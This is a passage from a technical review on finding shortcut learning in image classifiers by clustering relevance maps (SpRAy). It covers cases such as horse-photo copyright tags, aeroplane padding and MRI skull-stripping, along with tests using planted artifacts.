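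Anders and colleagues also observed that complex artifacts, such as the male torsos, separate best at deeper layers than simple ones do, such as the border and watermark on the mountain bikes. This fits the general finding that early layers of image networks respond to edges and colours, and later layers to parts of objects. But they observed the pattern in only a small number of artifacts, and an analyst can't use it to choose a layer for an artifact nobody has found yet.

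Delzer and Bender had more trouble with this step. For some datasets, they found usable clusters only after extensively tuning the layer, the number of eigenvectors, the preprocessing and the clustering algorithm. They knew which artifact they were looking for, so they could tell when a setting had worked. They doubt that someone who didn't know the artifact, or didn't know there was one, could have got the same results. τ helps because it can be computed without artifact labels, but the setting with the highest τ may be the one that best separates two valid strategies.

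### Does the feature belong to the class?

Once a cluster looks suspicious, the analyst checks the original images for what they have in common and the relevance maps for whether the network used it. Both are necessary, because the images in a cluster may share a conspicuous feature that has little relevance. It also helps to look at images from the rest of the class. If they have the same feature, it probably isn't what sets the cluster apart.

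The next step is to decide whether the shared feature belongs to the class. *Salient ImageNet (2021)* asked paid online workers to judge the features a network uses and gave them a simple rule. Core features are always part of the object's definition, as limbs are for a dog, while spurious features are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it. By this rule the bare chest is spurious, because swimming trunks are still swimming trunks when nobody is wearing them. The paper also gives a more formal version of the rule but calls even that incomplete, because other confounding factors may be at work.

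In statistics, a correlation is usually called causal if changing one variable changes the other, and spurious otherwise. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. They are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon, but raising the tide would not make the night brighter. The correlation is therefore spurious under the causal definition, but it is stable, so a model that used the tide to predict the light might work well for centuries.

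*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives good reasons to doubt that a statistical test could replace this judgement. In a toy model of language, Eisenstein finds that a feature can be correlated with the label even when changing the feature would not change the label. The reverse also happens. The word "not" could be equally common in good and bad reviews, although adding it to a sentence often reverses the meaning. Since almost every input feature has some correlation with the label, Eisenstein concludes that picking out the correlations that threaten a model's reliability takes domain knowledge. His argument is about text, but it applies just as well to images, where a class may correlate with lighting, camera angle, background and image size at once.

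The domain knowledge needed to decide whether a cluster is a shortcut depends on the task. Anyone can see that a watermark has nothing to do with horses. Delzer and Bender's case is much harder. Their dataset has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network has to classify as "primordial" or "growing". About 83% of the primordial follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large, so size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the images. The valid criterion, however, is the number of layers of granulosa cells around the follicle. An analyst who doesn't know this would find a cluster of large follicles labelled "growing" entirely sensible and approve the shortcut.

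*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a model that can process both images and text, for part of the judgement. The method clusters regions within each image, whereas SpRAy clusters whole images. It takes the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the theory that shortcuts are easy to learn and so produce confident predictions. It then divides the positive relevance in each image into a few regions. GPT-4o receives the image, the regions and the correct label, and identifies which regions cover something relevant to the class. A second step converts its answer into a yes or no for each region. In one example, the classifier had learned to use a hospital tag in the corner of a knee X-ray.

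This saves experts from marking thousands of images, but they still have to describe how to recognise each class. They can also supply examples of correct verdicts. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in applying the descriptions, but they could not make up for a description of growing follicles that failed to mention the cell layers.

### Adding and removing the feature

A candidate shortcut still needs confirmation even when the feature doesn't appear to belong to the class, because an analyst can misread a cluster. The most direct check is to change only the suspected feature and see how the prediction responds.

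Removing the feature shows whether the network depends on it. If the class score barely changes, the feature was either unimportant or one of several sufficient clues. Adding the feature to images of other classes shows whether it can produce the prediction by itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran both tests with the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Removing the tag lowered the horse score, and adding it to other images raised the score.

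*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for testing whether classifiers rely on backgrounds, accepts some reliance on context because people rely on it too. It treats that reliance as harmful when the contextual feature is enough to trigger the class without the object in the picture. This criterion is useful because it can be tested, but it is somewhat lenient. A network that recognizes a horse only when there is also a hurdle would pass, even though it would miss every horse in a field with no hurdle.

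Edits can also mislead. Painting over a watermark leaves a smooth patch, and the network may react to the patch. A sensible control is to paint over an equally large area elsewhere in the image and compare the two effects. Some features are hard to edit without changing others. Enlarging a small follicle, for instance, also enlarges its cells, and the network may respond to either change. In such cases it may be better to look for real images that break the correlation. For the swimming trunks, these would be photographs of shirtless men in jeans and of trunks without a wearer.

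Another option is a counterfactual explainer, a program that looks for a small, realistic change to an image that changes the classifier's answer. Delzer and Bender show two results for their smile classifier, which had learned to use a watermark. In one, the explainer gave an unsmiling person a smile. In the other, it left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder, and the classifier still switched to "smiling". Unlike with editing by hand, the analyst doesn't have to name the feature beforehand. But the changes have to be realistic and visible, because faint changes that look like noise can also switch a network's answer, and these reveal nothing about which features it uses.

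### Legitimate context and shortcuts

Some features remain debatable even after all the tests. SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's horse predictions. Two relied on the copyright tag and are clearly shortcuts. A third relied on the horse and its rider, and the fourth on wooden hurdles and other things found around horse riding.

Whether hurdles are a shortcut for recognizing horses depends on the task. They are reasonable evidence for someone sorting a photo archive, since pictures with hurdles very often also contain a horse, but they are useless at best for a system that warns drivers about horses on the road. Even the apparently valid strategy relies partly on context, because it uses the rider, who isn't part of the horse. Anders and colleagues accept that whether something is a shortcut depends on the observer's expectations and knowledge of the field. This dependence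 follows from defining shortcuts relative to a task, so no improvement in clustering would remove it.

The network that played Video Pinball is a similar case. It controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table and never used the flippers, which had no relevance in its maps at any point in the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this rational if the aim is a high score in the game, because the software allows it. A real pinball machine would register a tilt after a few strong shoves and end the turn, so the strategy is a shortcut if the aim is to play real pinball. It would also fail in the video game if an update limited nudging.

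It seems best to settle such cases by asking where the model will be used and whether the correlation will hold there. The blue padding around aeroplane photographs depends on a choice in the image-processing code, which could easily change. Hurdles will continue to appear near horses, though not near all of them. The harm caused by an error also matters, since a misfiled holiday photograph does much less damage than a missed tumour.

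The verdict also applies to only one class at a time. Delzer and Bender point out that a feature that is a confounder for one class can be part of a valid strategy for another. ImageNet, for example, has classes for both canoes and lakesides, and water is context for a canoe but makes up most of a lakeside picture. An analyst who marks water as an artifact for canoes should record the class, because a correction that removed the water feature from the whole network would make it worse at recognising lakesides.

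## Shortcuts found in benchmark models and medical classifiers

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the copyright tag on the horse photographs by reading relevance maps one at a time before they clustered the maps. People first noticed several of the best-known shortcuts in this literature in similar ways, and clustering then found them again. These shortcuts are useful for checking SpRAy, but SpRAy did not discover them, so each case below separates what clustering contributed from what people had already seen.

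### Copyright tags on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs. The first, a Fisher vector classifier, computes patch statistics separately for eight overlapping regions of the picture and passes them to a linear model. The second is a deep network, pretrained on ImageNet, that they fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC.

The problem with the horse class was not visible in the benchmark scores. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others, with 100 as the maximum. The deep network scored 72.1 across all classes and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0, but on horses they were almost level, at 81.6 and 80.5. The gap on birds was 35 points, so someone checking these scores for problems would have started there.

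About a fifth of the horse photographs came from one horse-themed website and have the tag at the bottom or bottom left. When the researchers erased it from one photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in that corner disappeared and the rest of the map stayed the same. The deep network's prediction hardly changed. The researchers then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

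Those examples are single pictures. A broader test compared recall, the share of horses a model detects, on photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

The same check was misleading for hurdles. Both models had higher recall on photographs of horses with hurdles, which suggests that both used the hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier had relevance on them. The deep network's relevance was on the horse and the rider's knees. Most of these photographs show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and this distinctive pose probably helped the deep network.

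Clustering also gave an overview of the whole class by sorting all the horse predictions into four strategies, two of them based on the tag. Doing this by hand would have been slow.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one model relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier summarises each region separately, which makes it easy to put a lot of weight on one part of the picture, and the deep network had already been trained on many horse-like animals in ImageNet. They didn't test these explanations separately, but the Fisher vector classifier's behaviour on boats fits the first one. It recognised boats by the water in the lower part of the picture. A boat that blocked the view of the water counted as evidence against "boat", and the model classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

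### Padding around aeroplanes

The main new finding on PASCAL VOC was that the deep network used padding, which the researchers had missed when they read the maps by hand. Their code shrank each photograph until its longest side measured 256 pixels, padded it to a square by repeating the outermost pixels, and cropped it to the central 227 × 227 pixels. For a wide photograph of a plane in a clear sky, this added plain blue strips above and below.

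To confirm what the clusters suggested, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways and recorded the average change in the "aeroplane" score. On aeroplane photographs every alternative lowered the score:

- Random noise lowered it the most.
- A random plain colour did less damage than noise.
- Sky blue did less damage than cropping the picture to a square, and much less than a random colour.
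- Mirroring the picture's own content into the border also lowered the score. This can repeat clouds and other structure at the edge.

This test alone is not conclusive, because the network had trained only on borders of repeated pixels, and any other border might have lowered the score by being unfamiliar. The second test is more convincing because it used photographs without an aeroplane label. Noise, mirroring and cropping again lowered the "aeroplane" score, but sky-blue padding raised it, which unfamiliarity would not explain.

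Plain padding raised the score more at the top and bottom of a photograph than at the sides. Of the photographs without aeroplanes, about 3,800 were wide and needed padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 were upright and needed it at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues sensibly suggest that photographers who point a camera at the sky leave out rooftops and trees, so the upper and lower edges of their pictures are usually empty.

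The network recognised aeroplanes mainly from the aeroplanes themselves and used the padding as supporting evidence. Most of its relevance for this class was on the aeroplanes, and the relevance in the middle of the example maps stayed almost the same with noise in the border. The researchers expect that such a model could report aeroplanes when a camera films empty sky, but they didn't test this.

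The code that prepared the photographs for the network created this artifact, so inspecting the originals could not have revealed it. This is a good reason to examine the inputs exactly as the model receives them.

### Strategies in two Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues used individual relevance maps, not clusters, to discover that the Video Pinball network nudges the table to steer the ball. After long training, the network's relevance was concentrated on a few high-scoring targets, so they watched the corresponding stretches of play and saw the nudging.

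The maps also showed how the network tracked its progress. An icon at the bottom of the screen changes each time the ball passes the target at the top right, and these icons had high relevance until the fourth pass. The screen then flashed white, and the relevance moved to the target at the top left.

Clustering recovered these phases from 941 moments of one recorded game. It also picked up the network's return to its opening routine near the end, when the ball bounced away from the left-hand target. The researchers had already noticed these phases, and the ones in Breakout, without clustering, so the result shows that the clusters correspond to something real but didn't reveal a new strategy.

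Clustering would have been a poor way to find the nudging, because the network nudged from start to finish. The clusters reflect where the ball was going rather than how the network moved it.

For Breakout, the researchers also used relevance maps to follow how the strategy developed during training, without any clustering. They measured the relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel through the bricks relative to their size on the screen:

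$$r = \frac{R_o / R_f}{A_o / A_f}$$

Here $R_o$ and $A_o$ are the object's relevance and area, and $R_f$ and $A_f$ are those of the whole screen. If the ball's region covers 1% of the screen and has 20% of the relevance, *r* is 20. The researchers saved 200 versions of the network from each of six training runs and gave every version the same recorded frames. The ball became relevant first and the paddle soon after. The tunnel became relevant after roughly 40 of the 200 rounds of training, and its share of the relevance levelled off at around round 80. A network with a smaller decision-making part never developed the tunnel strategy and missed about one ball in four.

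Watching the fully trained network also revealed a failure. If it lost the ball late in the game while the paddle was far from the centre, it could keep trying to move the paddle further right and never launch a new ball. In normal play it escaped only because the program replaced 10% of its moves with random ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues think it had seen too few nearly empty screens in training. A high score is weak evidence of how a network handles such situations, because they are rare for a network that plays well.

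### Watermarks, laptop lids and mannequins in ImageNet

Clustering played a larger part in the ImageNet findings. Anders and colleagues analysed a publicly available VGG-16 network, ranked the classes by separability score and looked for groups of relevance maps that were far from the rest. They confirmed many of the candidate artifacts by adding them to images of other classes. They pasted simple artifacts into the pixels. Complex artifacts, such as a mannequin's head, look different in every picture, so for these they added a concept activation vector to the activations in a hidden layer. They also tried this second method on some of the simple artifacts.

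| Class | Artifact | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Cutting pattern with the same piece shapes | Accuracy collapsed |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | Accuracy clearly lower |
| Carton | Small Alibaba watermark at the bottom right | Weak |
| Garbage truck | Watermark at the bottom left | Slight |
| Stole | Rounded picture corners | Little or none |
| Stole | Mannequin heads | Scores shifted towards "stole" (hidden layer) |
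| Laptop | Lids drawn by computer from one angle | Scores shifted towards "laptop" (hidden layer) |
| Mountain bike | Grey border with a watermark | Accuracy much lower (hidden layer) |

The pixel tests used the validation images from 100 classes, with the artifact pasted onto every image. The network had received ten more rounds of ordinary training on those classes to make it comparable with corrected versions.

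The jigsaw pattern had the largest effect, but it is also the most debatable shortcut on the list. A jigsaw puzzle can show any picture, and only the cuts make it a puzzle. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that for many images the pattern is the only feature that defines the class. It could still count as an artifact because the same piece shapes recur in the same places, so the network may have learned one template instead of what cuts look like in general. Some of the lost accuracy could also come from the pattern covering part of each image.

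The watermark on garbage truck images had high relevance and formed a clear cluster, but pasting it onto other images had only a slight effect, which surprised Anders and colleagues. The watermark may help the network mainly when the image also contains a truck. High relevance within a class therefore doesn't guarantee that an artifact can produce the prediction by itself.

The weak effect of the Alibaba watermark is easier to understand. The watermark appears in many ImageNet classes, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. It is also small and close to the edge of the image, so cropping during training may have removed it most of the time.

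Two of the clusters each consist of near-copies of a single image. The laptop pictures all show what appears to be the same computer on a white background, with different designs printed on the lid. The pictures with rounded corners always show the same person in the same blue stole, a long scarf. When two features always occur together, neither the cluster nor a vector computed from it can show which one the network uses. For the rounded-corner cluster, the vector seems to have captured the corners at an earlier layer and the stole at a later one.

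Anders and colleagues also tested whether the network uses mannequin heads as evidence for stoles. When they added the mannequin vector at layer 4, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53, with scores scaled so that the largest for each image had an absolute value of 1. But relevance maps for the vector at this layer covered the stoles as well as the heads, so part of the increase may have come from a legitimate feature. At layer 10, the vector picked out the heads almost exclusively. Adding it there still shifted the scores towards "stole", but the correct class stayed ahead on average. The network probably uses mannequin heads as evidence for stoles, though less strongly than the layer 4 figures suggest.

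Anders and colleagues also worked on coloured plasters in skin-lesion photographs and shirt collars in portraits, but people already knew about those artifacts.

### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's classification

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl et al., 2025) studied an artifact that, like the aeroplane padding, comes from preparing the data. Skull-stripping, a routine step before training, removes everything except the brain from a scan and leaves a sharp edge between the brain and an empty background.

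They took 990 MRI scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, all from ADNI, a widely used research database. They matched the groups by age and sex, and kept each person's scans together when splitting the data so that the network couldn't score well by recognising individuals. The classifier was a small three-dimensional convolutional network with 0.3 million parameters, because a standard one with 42 million tended to overfit.

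To see what information the network needed, they trained it on eight versions of the scans. Four showed the whole head and four showed only the brain. In each set of four, one version kept the normal shades of grey, and three turned every point black or white at a brightness cut-off set as a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter. A black-and-white scan keeps shapes and volumes but loses the contrast between grey and white matter, which also changes in Alzheimer's disease.

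They trained each version up to 30 times, using ten data splits and three random starting points, and then tested the networks on separate scans from Austria. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Cut-off | Whole head, ADNI | Brain only, ADNI | Whole head, Austria | Brain only, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (shades of grey) | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| 13.75% | about 63% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
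| 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten points, and then converting the images to black and white lowered it by zero to four points. Tinauer and colleagues compared the networks run by run on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons between the black-and-white images and the ordinary skull-stripped ones showed a significant difference.

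The networks could have reached similar accuracy in different ways, for example one by using texture and another by using shape. In the relevance maps for ordinary skull-stripped scans, relevance was mostly at the boundary of the brain. These maps had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with the maps for black-and-white brains, compared with 0.13 for whole-head greyscale scans. The correlations are moderate, so the networks may still have used some texture, but the outline was clearly important.

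This is less clearly a shortcut than relying on a watermark. The brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors use its volume as a marker, so a network that measures shrinkage is using a real sign of the disease, even if it neglects others. Tinauer and colleagues object that the network relies on an edge that software introduced, which could lead it to overlook changes in the tissue itself.

The Austrian scans give the strongest support for their view. Accuracy on these scans dropped by about nine points with skull-stripping and didn't drop without it, so the ten-point advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared. Brain volumes after skull-stripping also differed systematically from those in ADNI, although the processing steps were identical. A network that had learned to rely on the brain volumes in ADNI would therefore be less accurate on the new scans. However, the Austrian patients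 and healthy people came from two separate studies, so other differences between those studies could have affected the results.

Most of this evidence comes from changing the inputs and averaging the relevance maps, and less of it comes from clustering. Tinauer and colleagues ran SpRAy on maps from all eight versions, reduced to a resolution of 2 millimetres. In the three versions they compared most closely, only the whole-head scans with the highest cut-off gave clusters that matched the division into patients and healthy people. One of these clusters had relevance in the skull, which the researchers had not expected to be used for recognising Alzheimer's disease. When they clustered the skull-stripped network's mistakes, the healthy people it had misclassified as patients formed two groups, one with relevance in the temporal lobe and the other with more emphasis on the ventricles, the fluid-filled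 spaces inside the brain. Nobody has yet confirmed these useful leads by editing the scans.

### Transformers and data other than images

Recent applications remain close to the original one. Tinauer and colleagues cite a second 2025 paper of their own that uses spectral clustering on Alzheimer's classifiers, again convolutional networks, but this time with R2* maps, a type of MRI scan sensitive to iron. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in 2026 on image datasets with known shortcuts, and an earlier study had used it on images of diseased plants.

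It is less clear how much researchers have used relevance clustering to find unknown shortcuts in transformers (the architecture behind language models), in large general-purpose models or in data such as text and sound. There is no well-known success comparable to the discovery of the aeroplane padding. Clustering could in principle be used in all these cases, because it requires only a list of numbers for each example, and Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the numbers don't have to come from LRP.

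Comparing relevance position by position, as SpRAy does with pixels, makes little sense for text, because the tenth word of one sentence has no particular connection to the tenth word of another. Adding up each hidden unit's relevance over the whole text would avoid this problem, much as adding up a channel's relevance over all positions does for images. The analyst would then have to read the texts to work out what a cluster has in common, which takes longer than spotting the same tag in the corner of several horse photographs.

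## Tests with planted shortcuts: when clustering finds them and when it misses

Clustering relevance maps has found shortcuts in real datasets, but researchers can't tell from these cases how many it misses. To count misses, they have to plant an artifact themselves, so that they know which images contain it. They can then check separately whether the network learned to use the artifact, which matters because if the network ignores it, there is no shortcut to find.

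### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues ran such a test on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits in white on black. They made ten versions of the dataset and trained a small network on each. In each version, they tinted about 20% of the images of one digit in a distinct colour and left all other images untinted. To see whether a network had learned the colour, they tinted every image in the validation set and checked how often the network predicted the digit that had the tint in training. On untinted images, all ten networks were 98 to 99% accurate.

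The clustering linked each relevance map to its four nearest neighbours, kept two eigenvectors and split the maps into two clusters. The separability score τ then measured how far apart the clusters were.

| Tinted digit | Effect of tinting all validation images | τ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 | Accuracy below 30%, with many images mistaken for the tinted digit | High | Learned and found |
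| 8 | Many images mistaken for an 8 | Near zero | Learned and missed |
| 1 | Comparatively few mistakes | High | Unclear |
| 2, 4 | Little or no shift towards the tinted digit | Low | Hardly learned |

They draw no conclusion about digit 5, which also had a low score. τ therefore pointed to five of the six colours that clearly misled a network. The miss on digit 8 is serious because an analyst who inspected classes in order of τ would have left it until near the end.

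Digit 1 is harder to interpret, because tinting other digits only shows whether the colour can produce the prediction by itself. The network may have used the colour only when the shape also suggested a 1, much as the garbage truck watermark seemed to help mainly when there was a truck in the picture. In that case the high score is correct. The score could also be a false alarm, because tinted and white pixels have different values in the three colour channels, which might be enough to make the maps differ. The low scores for 2 and 4 suggest that the difference in pixel values isn't usually enough to separate the maps.

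This was a fairly easy test. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so each network saw roughly 1,200 tinted ones. Anders and colleagues also chose their settings knowing that the artifact was a colour and that two clusters was the right number. They trained only one network per digit, so a different random start could have changed some of the outcomes.

### Why backdoors are easier to detect

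A simpler approach would be to skip the relevance maps and look for unusual images in the network's hidden activations. Anders and colleagues tried this with Spectral Signatures, an existing method for detecting backdoors. For all images with a given label, it finds the direction *v* in which the activations vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction:

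$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of activations for image *i* and $\bar{a}$ is the average of these lists over the images. If 90 images lie at 0 along this direction and 10 lie at 10, the average is 1, so the 90 score 1 and the other 10 score 81.

The test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels. In the shortcut version, Anders and colleagues put the patch on 25% of the aeroplane images and kept the original labels. In the backdoor version, they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled those images "aeroplane". They measured how well the scores separated patched from unpatched images using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random patched image scores higher than a random unpatched one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

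The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor and barely above 0.5 for the shortcut. The patch was the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the rest of the image. As with the blue seven labelled "zero", the patch has to override everything else in a mislabelled picture, which changes the activations a lot. An aeroplane with a patch already fits its class, so the activations of the aeroplane images probably vary much more with things like the background or the angle of the plane than with the patch.

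Anders and colleagues take this as a reason to use relevance, which measures what contributes to a prediction rather than everything that varies between images. The argument is sensible, but they didn't run SpRAy on the CIFAR-10 images, so the experiment shows only that this outlier detector fails. If the network hardly used the patch in the shortcut version, the patch would hardly have appeared in relevance maps either.

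### Small groups and graded confounders

Delzer and Bender ran a much harder test on five datasets. Four were mentioned earlier: the synthetic squares with a bright or dark background, the smiling faces with a watermark, the Camelyon17 tissue images with two stain colours, and the ovarian follicles. The fifth uses the same celebrity photographs as the smiling task, but the network has to recognise blond hair and the confounder is gender.

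Every dataset except the follicle one has 1,000 images and comes in two versions. In the symmetric version, each class has 490 images that follow the usual correlation and 10 that break it. In the asymmetric version, only one class is split this way, and the other has 250 images with each value of the confounder. The follicle images keep their natural proportions, with more than a hundred images in each of the two smaller groups.

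Delzer and Bender clustered the maps of the training and validation images together and compared the resulting artifact labels with the true ones. They report what share of each group that SpRAy produced had the right label. Together with the group sizes, this gives the number of minority images found:

| Dataset and version | Images marked as minority | Correctly marked | Minority images that exist |
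|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark squares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright squares | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels | – | 10 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, healthy | No usable labels | – | 10 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 11 | 8 | 10 |
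| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Blond, both versions | No usable labels | – | 10 per group |
| Follicles, one class | 92 | 70 | 125 |
| Follicles, other class | 145 | 92 | 114 |

The labels were almost perfect for background brightness but too poor to use for gender. The worst usable result was in the smiling task, where SpRAy assigned 30 images of unsmiling people to the bold-watermark group. Only 6 of them (20%) belonged there, and the other 24 had a faint watermark. There were 10 images of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, so SpRAy left 4 of them among the other 470.

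Overall label accuracy does not reveal this problem. Across all four groups in the symmetric smiling dataset, 964 of the 1,000 labels were right. But someone who marked every unsmiling face as "faint watermark" and every smiling face as "bold watermark", without looking at the images, would have got 980 right and found none of the minority images. Errors in the minority images' labels matter a lot because correction methods depend on those labels.

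Clustering can also have trouble separating groups of equal size. In the asymmetric Camelyon17 dataset, the labels identified 9 of the 10 rare cancer images, but only about two thirds of the labels were right in the healthy class, where the two stain colours were equally common and guessing would have got half right.

The gender result may be partly due to the network relying less on the confounder, which should then leave a weaker trace in the relevance maps. The network's worst-group accuracy was about 40% in both versions, compared with 2% for the symmetric squares. This explanation doesn't work for the asymmetric smiling dataset, where worst-group accuracy was 1%. There the network clearly depended on the watermark, but SpRAy still produced no usable labels, which makes this the clearest miss in the study.

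It is also surprising, because a copyright tag was the main example in the original SpRAy paper. But a horse photograph either had the tag or didn't, whereas here every face has a watermark and only its opacity varies. An opacity of 0.49 counts as faint and 0.51 as bold, although nobody could tell the two apart, so there is no natural gap for clustering to find.

### What went wrong in the clustering

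Automatic clustering almost never gave Delzer and Bender usable labels. Of *k*-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, only DBSCAN occasionally worked. They got most of their labels by plotting the spectral embedding and drawing the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. On the bright squares, the hand-drawn clusters matched the true groups almost perfectly, while most of the automatic ones matched badly.

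They suspect that the algorithms couldn't handle groups of such different sizes. This can happen with *k*-means because it seeks the smallest total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres. Suppose 490 maps are spread evenly along a line 10 units long, and another 10 sit together 15 units from its middle. Giving the 10 maps their own cluster leaves a total of about 4,080. Cutting the line in half and adding the 10 maps to the nearer half leaves only about 2,520, so *k*-means favours this split even though it fails to isolate the small group. The spectral embedding can help by moving a small group further out, but only if the similarity graph already separates that group.

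A person looking at the plot sees the gap immediately, but has to decide which of many plots to trust. UMAP gave sharper groups than t-SNE but tended to split the majority into several pieces, which is misleading for someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. t-SNE often arranged the images in a smooth sequence from one value of the confounder to the other, with no obvious place to divide them. Delzer and Bender found that comparing several plots was most reliable.

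The choice of layer had the largest effect on label quality. For the squares, an intermediate layer separated bright and dark backgrounds well, while the penultimate layer split the majority group. For the smiling faces, the tissue images and the follicles, the last or second-to-last of the layers considered usually worked best. This broadly fits the pattern Anders and colleagues saw on ImageNet.

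In two datasets, features that nobody had planted influenced the clusters more than the intended confounder did. A few Camelyon17 images have a black bar across part of them. By chance, these images were all in the healthy class, and they stood out more than the ten images with the unusual stain. In the blond task, the photographs often clustered by background colour instead of gender.

Counting these cases as SpRAy failures is a little unfair. If the network did use the black bar, the clustering found a real shortcut that the researchers hadn't known about, which is SpRAy's purpose. Delzer and Bender had no true labels for the bar or the background, so they couldn't test whether the network used them. Researchers can use planted artifacts to count misses, but not unexpected successes.

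Looking at the relevance maps did not help predict these results. Clear, readable maps of the faces often led to poor clusters, while rougher maps of the squares led to very good ones. Delzer and Bender conclude that maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups, and that this matters more than whether a person finds them convincing. With ten varied faces in a group, there may not have been a consistent pattern.

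### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, that explanations of a trained model can help confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects. They find such explanations unreliable for detecting an unknown one.

The researchers planted three artifacts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, pairing each artifact with one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. To check that a network had learned a shortcut, they added the artifact to images that the network hadn't assigned to the paired class and measured how many switched to that class. They used networks where more than 85% switched, and compared them with clean networks where fewer than 10% did for any of the artifacts.

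They then compared relevance maps using a similarity index on which values above 0.75 mean that two maps look very similar and values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean that they look only slightly similar. For hand X-rays with the tag, the shortcut network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map with all its relevance on the tag, depending on the method. For the blur, the similarity was 0.13 to 0.21, so even someone who knew about this shortcut could not see it in the maps. The maps also gave false alarms, because when the clean network received X-rays with a tag, its maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map, although it didn't use the tag.

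The unknown case is harder to measure. Adebayo and colleagues represent it with images that lack the artifact, and compare the shortcut network's maps of these images with the clean network's. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for one method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three, so the maps from those three did differ. However, two clean networks with different random starts might also produce different maps, and a user who sees only one network has nothing to compare it with.

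Their experiment with people is easier to interpret. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for the networks that used a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
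|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance maps | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made the uninformed participants somewhat more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject the network. Only people who knew what to look for and could test for it by name rejected the network.

This is strong evidence against reading maps one at a time, but Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SpRAy. Their four relevance methods don't include LRP, and they assume that a user inspects one image after another. Their closest test was a small check of ACE, which cuts images into segments and clusters them. The tag came out as its own segment in only 25% of the examples, and ACE did badly on the stripes and the blur. But unlike SpRAy, ACE has to cut the artifact out of the image before clustering.

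SpRAy also doesn't assume that the user sees only images without the artifact. It uses the whole training set, where a natural artifact is present by definition, and it groups the affected images without anyone naming the artifact, as it did with the padding around the aeroplanes. Someone who receives a finished model without its training data can't use SpRAy this way, and the engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' opening example may well be in that position.

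Clustering can also work for features that aren't objects in the picture. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, distinguish artifacts with a clear location, such as plasters and rulers, from ones without, such as a slight change in colour or brightness between scanners. The blur is closer to the second kind, and so are Delzer and Bender's background brightness and stain colour. SpRAy gave very good labels for background brightness and mixed ones for stain colour.

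The harder part of the objection is that people could mistake a shortcut for a sensible strategy, as with the large follicles. Pahde and colleagues describe their framework, which can use SpRAy for its first step, as requiring no prior knowledge of the shortcut, but developers and medical experts still have to judge the unusual images it finds. Neither planted test shows how often they would make this mistake, because the people who examined the results in both tests knew which shortcut had been planted. A fairer test would give analysts a mixture of clean and shortcut networks without telling them which artifacts to expect, and count how many shortcuts they reported.

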